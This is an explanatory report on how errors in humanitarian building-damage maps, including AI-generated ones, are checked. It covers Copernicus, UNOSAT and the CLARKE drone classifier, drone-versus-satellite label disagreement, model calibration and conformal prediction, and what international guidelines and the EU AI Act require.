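A family may lose aid because of a map error if nobody catches the error first. Some mapping services have a person review every building on a map before releasing it. Others check a sample, or leave the checking to whoever receives the map.

### Who checks a map, and when

At Copernicus, people still make the damage maps, so the analyst who draws a map is also the first to check it. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, runs the mapping through contracts with companies and universities, according to the *Manual for CEMS-Rapid Mapping Products* (2020). The contractors check each product before distributing it. Copernicus also has a Validation Service, which Donezar Hoyos, Albizua Huarte and Amezketa Lizarraga describe in *The Copernicus EMS Validation service*. It works independently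 of the map's producers and can expose recurring errors, but findings that arrive after the rescue can only improve later maps.

AI has a small role in humanitarian damage mapping so far. *Examples from the Copernicus Emergency Management Service* (Salamon, 2026) lists mapping building damage after earthquakes and storms as a use of AI that the service is still investigating. El baz, Ebel and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Earthquake Response* on an international contest to map earthquake damage, and hope that such methods may help in real emergencies.

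Outside information sometimes prompts a correction. After an earthquake in Indonesia in November 2022, Copernicus delivered a map on time from cloudy, hazy images. News reports then described damage that the map did not show, so the analysts looked again and used radar to identify a new area to examine (Ceccato, Pekel and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023 COPERNICUS Emergency Management Service On-Demand Mapping Earthquake Workshop*). Damage in a village that no journalist had reached would not have prompted a second look in this way.

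UNOSAT's analysts check only a sample of buildings in the DISHA tool, but they can change the whole map by retraining the model with their own labels. Checking all 385,000 buildings that the tool scored in Jamaica would have taken one person more than 3,850 hours at Valentijn and colleagues' rate of fewer than 100 buildings an hour.

The International Charter supplies satellite images, and other organisations turn them into maps. UNOSAT covered half of the Charter's activations in 2023, according to Ceccato and colleagues. How well a map is checked therefore depends on who makes it, so two maps on the same Charter page may have been checked quite differently.

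The American Red Cross surveyed Rolling Fork on foot only after receiving Microsoft's map, so its findings came too late to change the first version.

### Which errors each check can find

The table compares an expert who reviews the images, volunteers who see only places a model has marked (as in MapSwipe after the Venezuelan earthquakes), and an inspector on site.

| Error | Expert | Volunteers | Inspector |
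|---|---|---|---|
| Sound roof marked as damaged | Usually finds it | Usually find it | Finds it |
| Collapsed house left unmarked | Finds it by searching unmarked areas | Never see it, unless it is near a mark | Finds it if the visits include unmarked houses |
| Cracked wall or crushed floor under a sound roof | Rarely finds it | Rarely find it | Usually finds it |
| House under cloud | Needs another image | Cannot find it | Finds it if the visits include the area |

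An expert can also ask for a different image. After the Beirut explosion in 2020, analysts working for Copernicus needed views from an angle of 30 to 45 degrees, because images taken from directly overhead did not show broken windows and façades. The analysts still missed damage that ground reports confirmed, especially in narrow streets where people had already cleared the debris.

A later image can mislead a reviewer too. After an earthquake in Zagreb, a drone photographed a badly damaged roof. The roof looked quite different in a satellite image taken three days later, because people had removed debris and made repairs. A reviewer who checked a damage map against the satellite image might have deleted a correct mark.

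Ceccato and colleagues report that satellite assessments are "well known" to undercount damage. One speaker at the workshop asked whether analysts could multiply their counts by a correction factor from earlier studies. That would work only if the buildings, images and kind of damage were similar to those in the earlier disasters. In Afghanistan, for example, the type of construction made damaged buildings hard to identify, and analysts waited several days for sharp enough images. A factor measured on concrete apartment blocks in Türkiye would be little help there.

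### The same buildings seen by drone and satellite

Checking a map against one image is a weak test if people label the same building differently depending on which image they see. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by auditing labels for 15,814 buildings in areas hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. About 90% of the buildings were in areas hit by Ian.

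The drone labels predated the audit and came from images with pixels of 2 to 5 centimetres. For the audit, 83 annotators from two high schools labelled the same buildings on satellite images with pixels of 30 to 64 centimetres. Both sets of labels used the Joint Damage Scale and the same building footprints. Researchers reviewed the satellite labels without looking at the drone images and changed nearly a quarter of the labels.

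Many buildings appeared in several satellite images, so the disagreement rate depends on which image represents each building:

| Satellite label compared with the drone label | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| One that agrees, if there is one | 29% |
| From the image closest in date to the drone flight | 32% |
| From the image closest in date to the hurricane | 33% |
| One that disagrees, if there is one | 36% |

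The study's headline figure of 29.02% is therefore the lowest of four estimates. An agency with one satellite image and no drone label to compare it with cannot choose the image that agrees with the label, so 32% or 33% is more realistic.

The satellite labels showed less damage than the drone labels. Of the buildings labelled as having minor damage from drone images, more were labelled undamaged from satellite images than were labelled as having minor damage. Of those with major damage in the drone labels, more than twice as many had minor or no damage in the satellite labels as had major damage. Both sets of labels had nearly the same number of destroyed buildings. A search team looking for flattened houses would have been little worse off using satellite images, but a repair programme would have started with far too few of the damaged houses that were still standing.

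Some of the disagreement may come from the labellers rather than the images, because different groups made the two sets of labels. Manzini and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the result, since labels from different satellite images of the same building disagreed only 7.4% of the time. But that figure probably understates ordinary labelling variation, because the reviewers looked at all the satellite images of a building together and could make the labels consistent. Two teams labelling the same satellite images separately would have given a better baseline. Still, random mistakes would not explain why the satellite labels consistently showed less damage.

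The audit had no field labels, so it cannot show which image was right, and it covers only hurricanes. Drone images are not a safe substitute for inspection either. Manzini and colleagues cite a National Academies report on Lake Charles, Louisiana, where officials relied on drone images instead of ground inspections after Hurricane Laura in 2020. People misjudged the damage in the images, so repairable houses were demolished, and the agencies rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

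Published error rates can hide the same problem. Microsoft's 96% recall in Black River, for example, may not include lighter damage that is hard to see from a satellite.

### CLARKE, a drone system for emergency managers

Drone teams at recent disasters have delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on site can look through. Researchers at Texas A&M University built a damage classifier, now called CLARKE, for these images. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes its first use, after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024.

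The team trained the model on six disasters and tested it on 4,092 buildings from four others. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.511, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. This is a fair test of transfer to new disasters, and the score is too low to rely on the model alone.

In Florida, the system assessed 222 buildings after Debby and 193 after Helene, taking a total of about 18 minutes. Members of the research team checked all the results before emergency managers received them. The study does not report how many results they changed or how accurate the final maps were, so the value of this check is unknown. The clearest problem people had to fix was misalignment between the drone images and other map data, which reduced performance by at least 39%.

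The researchers could check everything because there were only 415 buildings. They call this oversight unsustainable for wider use and want future models to flag their likely errors. Checking only the flagged results would save time, but reviewers would miss any error the model made with confidence.

The team also trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies in the system's benefits, its limits and the direction of its usual errors. By November 2026, 125 responders from 63 agencies had taken the training, according to Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026). In a course announced by Texas A&M University (2025), emergency managers practise interpreting the maps, learn about their blind spots and take a written test. The university and a Florida drone team run the system, so the managers depend on others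 to correct the map.

### What a map can publish

A map's producer can give users four kinds of information about its reliability:

| Information | What it helps decide | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence for each building | Which buildings to inspect first | Whether the model's confidence is justified in this disaster |
| "Unknown" marks | Where to send a drone or a team | The condition of those buildings |
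| Recall and precision for each area | How far to trust marked and unmarked buildings there | Which buildings are wrong |
| A range for the total, as in HASTE | How many repair kits or grants to plan for | Damage that the labellers could not see |

Public summaries often include less information about uncertainty. For the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, MIMU's *Conclusion of Copernicus EMS Activation* gives an estimate of 17,843 affected buildings in 57 areas, without a range. A Copernicus map of Zagreb gives its accuracy as "85% or better", but UN-SPIDER's *Copernicus Risk and Recovery Mapping* shows that this figure is an estimate based on the method, visual interpretation of very sharp images, and not a measurement of errors on that map.

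The wording of the damage levels also conveys uncertainty. IWG-SEM tested finer damage grades on past emergencies and found them unreliable, especially for light damage. It therefore reduced the scale to four levels and called the lowest "no visible damage" instead of "undamaged". In its guidance, it asks producers to tell users that such a building may still have structural damage. Software that shortens the label to "undamaged" removes this warning.

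The Copernicus workshop also proposed that contractors describe likely limitations before they start and illustrate them once the images arrive. Another proposal was to show which areas analysts had not yet examined, so that users would not mistake them for undamaged areas.

### Why a model's confidence can mislead

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often damage occurs. About 80% of the buildings it gives a 0.8 probability of damage should be damaged. A model that is well calibrated on past disasters can still be badly calibrated on the next one.

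A change in the damage rate is enough to cause this. If damaged and intact buildings look the same as before and only the damage rate has changed, then

new odds = old odds × (new damage odds ÷ old damage odds)

where odds are the probability of damage divided by the probability of no damage. Suppose a model is calibrated on data in which 24% of buildings are damaged, about the rate in xBD when minor damage counts. It gives a house a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4. In a town where only 7% of buildings are damaged, as in the İslahiye labels, the odds become 4 × (0.075 ÷ 0.316) = 0.95. The correct probability is about 0.49, so a mark that looks 80% certain is right only half the time.

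This formula does not work if the buildings or the images also look different. A model may give an unfamiliar roof a very high probability of damage because one of its features resembles damage in the training data.

Recalibration uses local labels to correct the model's damage probabilities. An analyst labels a random sample of buildings from the new disaster, and software fits a curve from the model's scores to the observed damage rates. This takes many labels, because even with 100 labelled buildings that the model scored near 0.8, the margin of error on their true damage rate is about 8 percentage points. Recalibration also normally leaves the buildings in the same order, such as when the model ranks an isolated collapsed house below hundreds of intact ones.

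### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each building a set of possible labels instead of a single probability. Singh, Moncrieff and colleagues (2024) apply it to satellite data in *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction*, although not to building damage. A simple version for a damage map would work as follows:

1. Analysts label 99 random buildings from the new disaster.
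2. For each one, the software calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. To be right about 90% of the time, the software sorts the results and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For every other building, the map lists each label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

A house with a 0.05 probability of damage gets only the label "intact". A house with a 0.30 probability gets both "intact" and "damaged", so an inspector knows the prediction is inconclusive. On average, each building's set of labels will include the correct one at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor, though a poor model will give more buildings both labels.

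The guarantee holds only if the labelled buildings are exchangeable with the rest, roughly meaning that they could have come from the same random draw. Labels from a town centre do not justify the guarantee in mountain villages. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps with machine learning, cites research on methods for cases where this assumption fails. No published study appears to have tested conformal prediction on a building damage map.

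An average of 90% can also hide a complete failure on damaged buildings. If 7% of buildings are damaged, a map that labels every building "intact" is right 93% of the time. The software can avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for damaged buildings, but analysts would have to label about 1,400 randomly chosen buildings to find 99 damaged ones. Choosing 99 obvious wrecks instead would leave out less visible damage.

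### How responders read these figures

There is very little evidence on this. Manzini and colleagues found that the practitioners they trained had little interest in the drone model's accuracy and asked only one question about its evaluation. They mostly wanted to know whether the maps would fit their existing software and procedures. Of the 21 who answered a survey, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 said maybe and one said no.

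This doesn't prove that responders would ignore an error rate. An overall F1 score is hard to use in the field, but a manager who knows that three in ten marked houses in the area are sound could send a different number of teams. The trainees may have been more interested in a figure like that, but the study did not test this.

Other sources warn that people may misread AI outputs, but they don't measure the problem. An article in the journal Alternatives Humanitaires points out that people can misunderstand confidence scores or rely too much on automated summaries. Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, argues that without clear information about a model's limits, teams may trust it too much or disregard it altogether. Utkar writes for Omdena, a company that builds such systems.

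Staff shortages may matter as much as users' understanding. Türkiye's disaster agency had access to Copernicus maps in 2023, but a member of the agency said it lacked people trained to use them. An exercise could test the value of published uncertainty by giving some teams a map with error rates and others the same map without them, then comparing where they send inspectors.

### International guidelines and policies

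After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, providers produced more than 300 maps in two weeks, with varying methods and quality. IWG-SEM's *Emergency Mapping Guidelines* (2015) aim to prevent a repeat. A map must state the place, type and date of the disaster, and the guidelines recommend describing the data sources and how the producer made the map, but they do not list an error rate among its contents. Organisations that map the same area should compare their results and, after delivery, ask users how accurate the maps were. IWG-SEM is a voluntary group, so nobody has to comply, according to its *Satellite-based Emergency Mapping Guidelines*.

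In 2022, the UN system adopted principles for the ethical use of AI. Under these principles, people should be able to override an AI system, and those affected by a decision should have access to the reasons for it. UN organisations should also assign responsibility to "humans or legal entities", which could mean an agency rather than a person. The principles set no accuracy standard for maps.

Red Cross organisations have no single rulebook for damage maps. The International Committee of the Red Cross published an AI policy in 2024, but national societies such as the American Red Cross are separate organisations with their own rules.

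### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk, and two of these uses could involve damage maps. The first is using AI to assess whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, when this is done by public authorities or others acting for them. The second is using AI to dispatch emergency services or set their priorities.

A classifier could fall into the second category if a European civil protection agency used it to rank streets for search teams, but a map for planning debris removal probably would not. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work and do not materially influence a decision, and a supplier might argue that its map is exempt on those grounds.

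Suppliers of high-risk systems must consider where customers will use them and declare how accurate the systems are. But the Act does not require new error rates for each area, so a supplier could base the declared figure on past disasters. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation, and anyone who believes someone has broken the Act can complain to a supervisory authority, but neither right guarantees a new decision about aid.

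The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind, so they may start later than the original date.

The Act's reach is also limited. It covers EU institutions, suppliers to the EU market and, in some cases, foreign systems whose results are used in the EU. It would generally not cover an American company's map that Jamaican officials use in Jamaica. UN bodies have legal immunities that make the Act hard to enforce against them, even when they work from Europe.

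| | Accuracy for each area | Appeal for someone the map missed | Named person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency mapping guidelines | Not among the listed map contents | No, only feedback from map users | No |
| UN principles | No | Access to reasons, but no set appeal route | No, an organisation can be responsible |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No, only declared accuracy for the system | Explanation and complaint, but no appeal to change the aid decision | Trained people must oversee the system, but no public naming |

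An agency can go further than these rules by refusing to use any map that lacks error rates for each area, giving residents a way to report damage the map missed, and naming the person who approved the map. Naming someone is fair only if that person had the time and evidence to find errors and the power to correct them. An analyst who checked a few hundred buildings out of 385,000 could not have known about one missed house in a village outside the sample.
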